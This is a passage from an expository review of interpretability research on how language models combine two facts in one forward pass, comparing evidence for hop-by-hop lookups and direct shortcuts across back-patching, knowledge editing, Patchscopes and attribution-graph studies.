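That is hard to do for every fact in a large pretrained model, so Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They run a prompt and save the vector at one position after a late layer, say layer 20. They then rerun the prompt and insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer, say layer 8. The saved information passes through the layers in between a second time, and one of them may store the fact needed to answer. The table shows the share of failed prompts that at least one back-patch corrected.

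| Model | Patched at the subject | Patched at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

A prompt counts as corrected if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Biran and colleagues have no rule for choosing the right pair in advance, and they do not present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions. Some of the corrections may also be luck, since disturbing a network in hundreds of ways will sometimes produce the right answer. Inserting vectors from unrelated prompts would show how often this happens. They also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already correct, but because any pair counts, this means only that at least one pair left each answer intact.

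The pattern of successful layers is better evidence. In Llama 2 13B, back-patches at the last token worked most often when they moved a vector from an upper layer to a low one. We would expect this if the model had the right information but too few useful layers left. This pattern does not show that the information was the bridge entity, because a vector from an upper layer may already contain a partly computed answer.

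### When the bridge beats the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that one kind of error dominates on prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. In 568 chains that involve only people, Llama 2 7B preferred the right answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge, here Maria, in 42.4%. In the other 5.3%, it skipped the first relation and preferred the equivalent of Constanze, Mozart's own wife. If the second fact were simply out of reach, there would be no particular reason for one wrong answer to be more common than the other.

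To find out why, Yu and colleagues estimated how much individual neurons at each layer and position contribute to the output. Their method, logit flow, scores a neuron in the deeper layers by how much its output v raises the log probability of the predicted token s when added to the layer's input h:

importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h).

It then traces which earlier neurons activate the important ones. When the model wrongly answered with the bridge, information from the position of the first relation ("mother") had a stronger influence than when it answered correctly. Activation patching showed a similar trend.

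Word order explains this result, which seems odd because a lookup ought to need the information at "mother". When the model processes "mother", it has no access to "spouse", which comes later, so the vector there is identical to the one in "Mozart's mother is". By the upper layers, that vector strongly favours Maria. The last position receives this information around layer 28, leaving only layers 28 to 31 to turn Maria into Leopold. Those layers do raise Leopold's score, but the same information raises Maria's score more.

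Yu and colleagues therefore partly agree with Biran and colleagues. The bridge entity appears late in both accounts, but in Yu and colleagues' account the second lookup does begin, and the bridge entity outweighs its result.

Newer models make the same kind of error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on 20 two-hop chains. The models recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions correctly, depending on the model and wording. Typically they gave the bridge instead, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Such errors are good evidence that the first lookup worked, but they do not show that the bridge arrived late, since a model with no second lookup might also answer "Denmark".

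Yu and colleagues' repair, back attention, gives a low layer access to what higher layers have computed. The model first completes a normal forward pass. A low layer then attends to the saved vectors from the layers above it, at every position visible to the token, and adds the result to its own input. The model then runs the pass again. In the Mozart example, the model learned to bring the vectors for "mother" from layers 27 to 30 into layer 6 at the last position.

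After the added weights were trained, accuracy on Biran's two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. Much of this gain could come from the training itself, because the baseline models had no such training. Models trained from scratch on addition give a fairer comparison. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8%, the same model with back attention 93.8%, and a two-layer transformer 92.5%. But back attention also runs the layer twice, so the benefit may come from extra depth in general, as in the looped transformers described earlier.

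### Old answers that survive an edit

A model that answers a multi-hop question correctly may not have used the intermediate entity. Ju and colleagues tested for this with knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model's weights. They edited facts in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three standard methods, then asked a multi-hop question about each edited chain of facts in three wordings. If the model answered every single-hop question with the new facts but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question, they counted this as a failure caused by a shortcut.

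After editing, the model still gave the old answer for at least one of three wordings in 15% to 24% of chains, depending on the model and the editing method. In 9% to 12% of chains, it gave the old answer for all three. These failures were more common when the subject and the old answer often appear together in text, as expected if the model had learned a direct association between them.

Ju and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts by zeroing the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answer, for chains whose subject and answer appear together more than ten times. This reduced old answers from about 29–32% of chains to 21–25% in Llama 2 7B, and by 0.5 to 4 percentage points in GPT-J. The share of chains with at least one correct new answer rose or fell by less than three points, so suppressing the old answer seldom produced the new one.

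An answer that stays the same after an edit may come from a multi-step lookup that uses the outdated bridge entity, rather than from a shortcut. After the edit that moves the Olympics from Japan to France, a model might output "France" when prompted directly but still form Japan while processing the longer question, then look up Japan's continent and output "Asia".

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives evidence that this happens. For each edited fact, it compares the bridge's vector with the original model's vectors for the new and old entities, across the layers where the second hop reads the bridge. Under three editing methods that do not directly adjust the bridge, models answered 36% to 45% of questions correctly when the bridge's vector resembled the new entity's in most of those layers, and 14% to 24% otherwise. Methods that changed the bridge more thoroughly had higher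 accuracy, up to 71%.

Some of the failures that Ju and colleagues attribute to shortcuts are therefore probably cases where the edit didn't change the bridge entity. The link with co-occurrence still suggests that many are real shortcuts, because there is no obvious reason why an outdated bridge entity would remain more often when the subject and the final answer appear together.

### Recognising each path from the activations

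In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for internal signs that distinguish shortcuts from latent reasoning. They first sorted questions by the model's behaviour. A question counted as a shortcut if the model could still answer it with part of it hidden, such as the subject or a relation. It counted as latent reasoning if the model could not do this and also named the right bridge entity when it wrote out its steps. For Llama 2 7B, they found 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 latent-reasoning questions.

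Blocking attention from the last token to the subject lowered the probability of the answer for both lookups and shortcuts, with a peak drop of 40% to 50%. Both depended on information from the subject, although the drop began slightly earlier for shortcuts.

The difference lay in what the subject's vector contained. Yang and colleagues took the 1,000 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at the subject and measured what share of them appear in Wikipedia passages about the bridge. In Llama 2 7B, this share was 58% for latent reasoning and 5% for shortcuts. The corresponding share for the answer hardly differed, at 38% and 35%. They turned this into a measure they call the Attribute Rate Ratio:

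ARR = log(share related to the bridge / share related to the answer).

A positive value indicates latent reasoning. The measure matched their original classification about 90% of the time in eight models.

That figure measures agreement between two indirect tests, not how accurately they identify the true mechanism. The sorting method also gives each question a single label, although a model that can answer by a shortcut may run a multi-step lookup at the same time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is indirect.

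Their interventions give stronger evidence for the latent-reasoning questions. They lowered the scores of bridge-related tokens at the subject, converted the altered scores back into a vector, and let the model continue. The probability of the right answer fell substantially, though less in Llama 2 13B than in the 7B model. Repeating this on the shortcut questions, where it should have little effect, would show whether the model uses the bridge differently for the two groups.

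They also fine-tuned the models on text in which subjects and answers appeared together more often. In Llama 2 7B, the share of bridge-related tokens on the latent-reasoning questions dropped from 58% to 27%, while the answer's share barely changed. This suggests that learning a shortcut can weaken the lookup as well as compete with it.

### Answers that appear before bridges

Liu and colleagues questioned whether models resolve hops in order. Most evidence for an ordered circuit in pretrained models came from two-hop questions, so they used MQuAKE, which has chains of up to four hops. Ju and colleagues drew their questions from the same benchmark.

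They selected questions that GPT-J or Llama 3 8B answered correctly, both as a whole and for each hop separately. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which they could decode each entity. The table compares that layer for the first bridge entity at the subject's position and for the answer at the last token, before any filtering for noise.

| Model | Hops | First bridge, average layer | Answer, average layer |
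|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Biran and colleagues found that on two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears in much earlier layers than the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this gap almost closes at three hops, and at four the answer appears first. Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion. If the measurements are right, a strict hop-by-hop circuit could not produce it.

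GPT-J does not show this reversal for the first bridge, even at four hops. At the last token, the answer becomes decodable before any of the bridges. But a model can use a bridge at the subject's position without copying it there, so this is weaker evidence about the order of the lookups. GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly, compared with 275 for Llama 3 8B.

Individual questions also vary a good deal around these averages. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became decodable before the first bridge on 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. These figures include only questions for which Patchscopes found both entities, 116 of which have four hops. If the layers at which the two entities become decodable were unrelated and similarly distributed, the answer would come first about half the time. So only the four-hop result points clearly to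 a reversed order, and the two-hop result shows only a tendency for the bridge to come first.

Liu and colleagues explain the results with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction, which extends Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall single facts. In the extended version, recall happens in two ways. Vertical recall builds up facts at one position as the vector moves through the layers. Horizontal recall uses the words read so far, so likely answers can appear at the last token before the model has worked out the bridges. Liu and colleagues compare these early answers to intuition. Deeper attention layers then select an answer from everything the model has recalled.

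They write the probability of an answer e given a prompt x as a sum over possible paths π:

P(e | x) = Σ P(π | x) P(e | π, x).

The two main paths are a chain of single hops and direct recall of the answer. On this account, back-patching works because it makes the answer easier to recall in the lower layers, whether or not the model identified the bridge entity late. The account also suggests that a model that knows every fact can still fail because the longer question doesn't trigger enough recall of the later facts, or because attention doesn't select the right answer from what the model recalls. On failed questions, the later entities were harder to decode in the lower layers, and the final answer often did not stand out even in the upper layers.

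The sum can fit almost any mixture of lookup and shortcut, so it is more useful for describing results than for predicting them. It agrees with the results, but so would a simpler account in which a hop-by-hop lookup runs alongside a direct association.

### What the order of layers can show

An answer that becomes readable early could come from a shortcut, from several facts recalled in parallel, or from noise in the decoding. Liu and colleagues' controls address some of these possibilities more fully than others.

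Patchscopes output from low layers can be close to random, and random text often mentions countries and cities, which may happen to match an entity in the chain. To reduce this noise, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs that least resembled the original question, either across the whole dataset or separately for each question. The four-hop reversal in Llama 3 8B remained after filtering, but the answer's lead over the first bridge shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with the dataset-wide filter and 0.8 with the per-question filter. Some of the apparent reversal was therefore noise, and what remains is small. With either filter, the second bridge was decodable at the subject before the answer was decodable at the end.

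The filters can't remove facts that Patchscopes itself retrieves during its second run. Decoding the same positions in questions with different answers would help by showing how often each answer turns up regardless of the question.

Decoding can also miss information that is present, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. If Patchscopes detects answers more readily than bridges, the order in which they appear may be an artefact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* gives an extreme example from 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knows. Where the text stated these facts, the logit lens ranked the right entity among its top ten tokens for 78% of them, but at the bridge it did so for at most 0.1% in layers 8 to 26.

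The layer at which the intermediate entity appears also depends on the threshold for calling it readable. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applied the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the average effect of later layers, to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-3-4B-it. At the position of "Dallas", "Texas" ranked highly from layer 6 but became the top word only at layer 28. In the paper's single-fact tests on the same model, changing the entity's vector had no effect after layer 21 or 22, because its information had already passed to later tokens. Requiring "Texas" to be the top word would therefore place the intermediate entity at a layer too late for the model to use it.

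Liu and colleagues controlled for shortcuts less thoroughly than Biran and colleagues did. They required the model to know each individual fact, which removes questions it could answer only by luck or direct association. But a model that knows every fact may still use a shortcut, and Liu and colleagues did not follow Biran and colleagues in repeating the questions without the subject or the first relation. The relations in a four-hop question can narrow down the answer considerably, so a guess based on them could appear early at the last token.

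Their activation patching experiments on GPT-J copied activations from a run with a noisy subject into a normal run. Patching the last few tokens, in low layers, reduced the probability of the right answer more than patching the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Since the noise was only in the subject, a guess from the relations alone would not explain this. Information about the subject must reach the last few tokens in low layers and affect the answer, though that information could be the subject's identity rather than a recalled answer.

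In Llama 3 8B, the same intervention had a much weaker effect at the last tokens than at the subject. This is a problem for inferring mechanism from layer order. The answer precedes the first bridge most clearly in Llama 3 8B, where the early signal has little effect, and does not precede it in GPT-J, where the signal has the most effect. Evidently, a signal can be readable early without having a causal effect early.

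These controls also don't test parallel recall. Patchscopes could often decode entities from every hop at the subject, and the vectors there gradually came to resemble those for later single-hop questions. Both findings are consistent with a model that recalls bridges and answers together. Only changing the bridge can show whether the model then uses it to choose among the answers, which would still be a lookup, or ignores it, which would be a shortcut.

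### What a hop-by-hop circuit explains

Zahedi and colleagues swapped the intermediate entity in questions that ask for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. At the city's position, they removed the part of the vector that the Jacobian lens associates with the original state or country and added the part for another. The model then gave the capital of the new state or country in 92% to 98% of cases. On the Dallas prompt, replacing Texas with California changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%).

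This is much better evidence for a lookup than the order of the layers, and it also shows where the lookup happens. The model uses the bridge at the city's position. Editing the bridge at the last token did not redirect the answer, even though "Texas" became the top word there at layer 25 and "Austin" followed. This may explain why, puzzlingly, in three of the six models Biran and colleagues studied, the answer became decodable at the last token earlier, on average, than the bridge did there. An ordered lookup can produce that pattern if the last token's copy of the bridge is a by-product.

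A hop-by-hop circuit explains why models often answer with the bridge entity, since they can give it in place of the final answer only after the first lookup succeeds. It also explains why some failures disappear when information passes through the lower layers a second time.

Ordered lookup does not explain how a model can answer without the first fact. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop. Direct associations easily explain both this result and old answers that survive a successful edit to the bridge. The evidence for ordered lookups in chains of three or four real facts is also thin, because most interventions test only two.

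Even for two hops, the swaps may not be representative. Zahedi and colleagues studied states and countries, and models handled country bridges best in the filtered tests described earlier. Their Dallas edit also added four times as much of California as it removed of Texas, and an edit that strong may overwhelm a shortcut.

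## Attribution graphs that show lookup and shortcut together

An attribution graph maps how the concepts active inside a model influence one another and the next token on a single prompt, so it can reveal several routes to the same answer. Unlike most probing and patching experiments, it doesn't require researchers to guess the bridge entity first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one, and Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

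### How to build the graph

A model's neurons are hard to use as the units of an attribution graph because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

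The features in layer ℓ read the residual stream x(ℓ) and switch on if their input is above a threshold:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(R(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where R(ℓ) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. An active feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The estimate of the MLP output in layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

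ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Training reduces the gap between this estimate and the real MLP output, with a penalty for using many features at once.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.

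To study a particular prompt, the researchers remove this mismatch. They record how strongly each position attends to the others in the original model and freeze those attention patterns. They also add error nodes, which supply the part of the original MLP output that the features don't reproduce. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

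With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct connections between them. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then labels each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and groups features that play the same role into "supernodes". This usually takes an hour or two per graph.

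### The Dallas graph

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. Besides features for the words "Dallas" and "state", Lindsey and colleagues found these groups:

| Group | What its features do |
|---|---|
| Texas | Respond to many topics connected with the state, without being specific to one city |
| capital | Respond to the word "capital" or to the concept, in some cases across several languages |
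| say a capital | Make the model more likely to name a capital city |
| say Austin | Make the model more likely to output "Austin" |

In the graph's lookup path, the Dallas features, with some help from "state", activate the Texas features, and the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.

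A direct edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both genuine two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning on this prompt.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature to minus twice its normal activation.

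| Suppressed group | Haiku's output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| state | Austin 91% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | Austin 6%, no word above 11% |
| capital | Texas 66% |
| say a capital | Texas 76% |

Suppressing the Dallas features also switched off the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital", as expected from the graph. Haiku still named a state capital, so it can guess from the relation alone. When either group of capital features was suppressed, Haiku named the bridge entity, Texas. Naming the bridge entity is also the most common mistake in the studies of two-hop errors described earlier.

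The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place. They had found these replacement features with matching prompts, such as one about Oakland for California.

| Inserted place | Strength relative to normal | Haiku's output |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing 66% |
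| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

These swaps are strong evidence of a lookup, because neither general damage to the network nor an association with Dallas would produce the right capital for all five places. The places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

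### Why a successful swap gives no shares

The swap shows that the bridge can steer the answer, but as noted earlier, a strong swap can overwhelm a shortcut. A simple calculation shows how large that shortcut could be. Suppose the lookup normally adds L to the score of "Austin" and the shortcut adds S, and that a lookup from California would add L to the score of "Sacramento". If effects scale with activation, setting Texas to −2× and California to 2× gives

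Austin: −2L + S
Sacramento: 2L

Sacramento scores higher than Austin whenever S is less than 4L. With L = 2 and S = 6, the shortcut supplies three quarters of Austin's original score, but after the swap Sacramento scores 4 and Austin scores 2. Real networks are not this linear, but the example shows that a swap can succeed even if the shortcut normally supplies most of the original answer's score.

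The same limit, S less than 4L, applies to the fourfold California edit by Zahedi and colleagues described earlier.

A weaker swap would better show whether the lookup or the shortcut is stronger. If the researcher sets Texas to zero and activates California at its normal strength, Austin scores S from the shortcut and Sacramento scores L from the lookup, so the model answers Sacramento only if the lookup is stronger. The researcher could then roughly estimate the balance between the two by gradually increasing California's strength and recording when the answer changes. This estimate would probably understate the lookup, because the transcoder captures only part of the model's representation of Texas and the rest would still favour Austin.

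In principle, the graph's edges could also give shares, since they add up to each feature's input. But those shares would describe the replacement model and leave out whatever the error nodes contribute.

Probabilities are also a poor measure of how much a path contributes when the answer's probability is already close to 100%. At 98%, the odds for "Austin" are 49 to 1. Removing a shortcut that adds 1 to its logit would divide the odds by about 2.7, to 18 to 1, but the probability would only fall to 95%. Measuring logits avoids this problem.

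### The evidence for the shortcut

The evidence that both paths operate is much stronger for the lookup than for the shortcut. The inhibition and swap experiments support the lookup in Haiku itself, whereas the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" was found in the replacement model. Suppressing Dallas can't test that edge separately, because both paths begin at Dallas.

Parallel paths are easier to test when they start from different words. Ameisen and colleagues tested two such paths in the 18-layer model with the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path runs from Michael Jordan to basketball, and the other from "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either starting group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, which confirms that the paths are largely separate.

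In the Dallas experiment, suppressing the Texas features left the "say Austin" features at about 21% of their normal activity, so something else must also activate them. The shortcut is one candidate, but the "say a capital" features also activate them, and so could any part of the model's representation of Texas that the transcoder missed.

The direct edge could even be an artefact. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP outputs, and its features can write to any later layer. Because Dallas is always in Texas, training could make a Dallas feature write some of what the original model computes from Texas. The graph would then show a direct edge where Haiku performs a lookup. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a transcoder may use correlations in the data to produce the right outputs through a different mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple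 Mechanism*, which applied the method to a number-comparison task in GPT-2, also found hints that transcoders may break a computation down differently from the original model.

A shortcut on this prompt is still plausible, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text. Researchers could test for one by replacing the Dallas features with Oakland's while holding the Texas features at their original values. If the score of "Austin" fell, some of that score must have come from Dallas by a route that bypasses those Texas features.

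### One hundred capital questions

A single prompt can't show how common this circuit is, and labelling graphs by hand is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates the labelling with GPT-5 mini, which describes each feature and then groups the descriptions. On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the model's groups were about as easy to interpret as the human ones, or easier.

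They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 100 questions of the same form as the Dallas one. The bridge is a US state in 50 of the questions and a country in the other 50. They used transcoders whose features write only to their own layer, and pruned each graph to between 40 and 80 features.

GPT-5 mini found a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand and found that two contained features for the bridge that GPT-5 mini had not grouped. The remaining pruned graph had none.

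When they then set a bridge group's activation in the model to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell, and when they doubled the activation, the probability rose. This happened both on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong, so a weak bridge signal may partly explain some of its mistakes.

These results make it unlikely that the Texas features in the Dallas graph are specific to one prompt or one model. They are weaker evidence of a lookup than a swap would be, because amplifying Texas could make every word connected with Texas more likely, including "Austin". GPT-5 mini's input also includes the question and the model's top predictions, which could bias its group names toward a particular bridge, although its instructions are to name groups only from the feature descriptions.

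The study doesn't show how often a shortcut accompanies the lookup. Its labelling method uses the descriptions of features and ignores the edges between them, so it would not detect a direct link from a city to a capital. Counting such links in the same 100 graphs would be a natural next step.

### Other tests on open models

Anthropic released tools for building these graphs on open models, and other groups have developed their own. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, built a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma 2. They grouped 458 of its 1,182 features into eight supernodes, which closely match the groups in Haiku.

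They also tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin by suppressing that state's features and amplifying Texas's. This worked for 72.8% of the pairs. The figure is less informative than it looks because they counted a swap as successful if at least one version of the edit worked. Every swap also had the same target, so an edit that simply made "Austin" more likely would count as a success. The swaps in Haiku are more convincing in this respect because each inserted place produced a different capital.

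Other researchers trace circuits without a replacement model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own MLP neurons, and found that they give about as sparse a description of the model's computations as learned features do. *ADAG* (2026), by the same researchers, groups these neurons automatically and steers each group separately.

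On the Dallas question, steering most of the groups left the probability of "Austin" at around 90% or higher. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93%. Suppressing Haiku's "say a capital" features also changed its answer to "Texas". In both models, the bridge entity seems to be available as an answer when the last step is disrupted. The groups that had little effect may still matter, because other groups could compensate for them.

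The swaps by Zahedi and colleagues don't depend on a transcoder either. But the experiments used only the questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly, which were 25 of the 46 US questions and 30 of the 51 international ones. The swaps' high success rate therefore applies to questions on which the circuit already worked, and doesn't explain why the model failed on the rest.

### Which questions the method can reach

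Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and describe the examples as existence proofs. The Dallas result shows that a production model can perform a lookup in a single forward pass, but it does not show how often Haiku does so.

Even the successful graphs are incomplete. Birardi and Paulo report a replacement score of 0.53 for the 458 grouped features in Gemma 2, meaning the graph can trace just over half of the influence on the answer back to the words of the prompt. The rest comes from error nodes, which also absorb the contributions of features left out of the graph. A lookup or shortcut could run through these nodes without appearing as a path.

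Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model attends to the position that holds information about Texas, only show that the information reaches the last position. A later method from the OpenMOSS group adds interpretable units for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, has used it to redo the Dallas graph on Qwen3-1.7B.

The choice of prompts also affects the balance between lookup and shortcut. Transcoders learn fewer features for obscure people and places, so error nodes dominate the graphs for questions about them. Long chains are also difficult, because the method loses information at every step. It therefore works best on short questions about famous facts, where the model is most likely to have learned a direct association from training text.

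Lookup and shortcut may therefore appear together more often in published graphs than in questions generally. The filtered questions in SOCRATES, whose subjects and answers rarely appear together, would make a better comparison. If their graphs contained the bridge but no direct edge from subject to answer, the edge in the Dallas graph would be more likely to reflect a learned association. If the direct edge appeared just as often, it would more likely be an artefact of the transcoder. Questions with a country as the bridge would be best to start with, because models can often answer them directly and countries are famous enough for a transcoder to have learned features for them.

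## Why writing the intermediate step changes the computation

Models that rarely combine two facts directly usually succeed once they write the first one down, as GPT-4o did on the SOCRATES questions. The main reason is that writing lets a model use the results of its upper layers in its lower ones.

### Back to the first layer

Suppose a 32-layer model computes in layer 20 that Dallas is in Texas, but stores the capital of Texas in layer 12. When it answers directly, it can't look up the capital, because "Texas" can only influence layers 21 to 32. Processing more tokens doesn't help, because attention in layer 12 at a later position can read only what earlier positions held when they entered layer 12, before layer 20 computed "Texas".

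Only the output token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. If the model writes "Texas", the next forward pass starts with the embedding of that word, so the information goes through all 32 layers. Completing "The capital of Texas is" now requires only a single fact, which the model can look up in layer 12 as it would if a user had typed the sentence.

Writing the bridge entity also puts it into a form that the lower layers can use. In the standard model that Zhang and colleagues trained, the bridge's vector inside a two-hop question had almost nothing in common with its vector as an input word. A written word always enters the model in the same form, so the lookup learned for "Texas" will work on it.

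Writing the intermediate step also makes the model choose one word. Inside the network, the vector for Dallas mixes Texas with many other attributes of the city, some of which may interfere with the second lookup. The written token "Texas" leaves out those attributes, along with the probabilities of other answers. If the model writes "Oklahoma" by mistake, the next lookup will therefore start from Oklahoma.

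Back-patching, back attention and looped layers all create a similar return route inside the network, which may be why they help with two-hop questions.

### Storing each fact once

If a network can't feed an intermediate answer back into its earlier layers, it may need several copies of the same fact. An invented world of 1,000 people, each with 10 relations to other people, such as mother or boss, contains 10,000 single facts and 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 two-hop questions. The table shows how many entries a network has to store to answer every question with a given number of hops.

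| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every answer | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Keep a copy of the facts for each hop | about 20,000 | about 30,000 | about 40,000 |
| Write each intermediate step | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With written steps, the same 10,000 entries serve every hop because each lookup starts again from the first layer.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used this difference to test which method transformers learn. Their study, published by the research group EleutherAI, builds on an earlier finding that transformers can memorise about 2 bits of information per parameter. In the example, each entry picks out one of 1,000 people, which takes about 10 bits. Two-hop questions would therefore need roughly 50,000 parameters with written steps, 100,000 with two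 copies of the facts, and 500,000 with memorised answers. (These figures leave out the people's names and whatever the network needs to read the question.)

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people and four other attributes, such as a birth city. From each model's prediction loss, they calculated how much information it must have stored if it used a given method. If that method is the right one, models close to full capacity should store about 2 bits per parameter by this calculation.

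When models answered directly, the results best fit the assumption that they stored two copies of each fact. Models that wrote the intermediate step stored more than they could have if they had needed two copies, and came close to the amount predicted for one copy.

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter is imprecise. On single facts, the models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter, and the results for direct answers followed curves that the simple theory doesn't predict. But a 20% error is small compared with the factor of two between one copy and two, or the factor of about 17 between single facts and memorised answers. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for these models, though the evidence is indirect.

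### Which facts become usable

The two-copy account also predicts which new questions a model can answer. Because each hop has its own copy of a fact, the model should be able to use a fact in a given hop only if training used it in that hop. Johnston and colleagues tested this by teaching every fact individually but leaving particular people, relations and facts out of the two-hop training questions.

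When answering directly, models failed on every question that needed something left out in this way, but they could answer new combinations of facts they had practised in the right positions. This limit is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues found, since their model eventually learned to use most unpractised facts as first hops. Ye and colleagues saw the same late improvement only when most of the facts took part in two-hop training, so the mix of training data may explain the difference.

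When models wrote out the steps, they always generalised to facts left out of the second hop. Models have the most trouble with these facts when answering directly, so this supports the re-entry explanation well. But the models never generalised to people left out as subjects of two-hop questions, and results for the other omissions varied from run to run. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the models had learned which words were likely at each point in the written answer, and that this habit competed with the general rule. Writing "Texas" makes the second fact available, but the model still has to learn to write it for an unfamiliar subject.

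Linear probes gave no evidence of this. They recovered the bridge entity no better from models that seemed to combine facts than from models that seemed to have memorised answers, although the logit lens had recovered it easily in a similar experiment by Wang and colleagues. Either the bridge entity was present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the two-copy account is missing something about how these models work.

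### Small models trapped in memorisation

A network does not always learn the most compact method, even when it is short of capacity. Johnston and colleagues cut the number of relations from 17 to 4 and kept the training ratio at ten two-hop questions to one single-fact question. The models memorised two-hop answers one by one, learned little about the single facts, and failed on every kind of new question.

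The number of relations determines how often each question appears. With 4 relations, there are four times as many two-hop questions as single facts, so each two-hop question appears 10/4 = 2.5 times as often as each single fact. With 17 relations, the ratio is 10/17, or about 0.6. Memorising one two-hop answer therefore reduces the average loss more than learning one fact when there are 4 relations, but less when there are 17.

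In the four-relation world, each person had four other attributes as well. For 1,000 people, that makes 8,000 single facts and 32,000 two-hop answers. Storing two copies of every single fact would take 16,000 entries, half as many as storing every two-hop answer. But to switch from memorising answers to combining facts, a network already at capacity must first overwrite some memorised answers with single facts, which increases its loss until it has learned enough facts to combine. Johnston and colleagues suggest that gradient descent gets stuck for this reason. They infer this from the models' performance and capacity, and did not test it by intervening on training.

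### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, identified a circuit that uses written steps in this way. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to write out every intermediate state of a calculation. One of their tasks was parity, which is to decide whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. The state starts at 0, and each digit updates it by the rule

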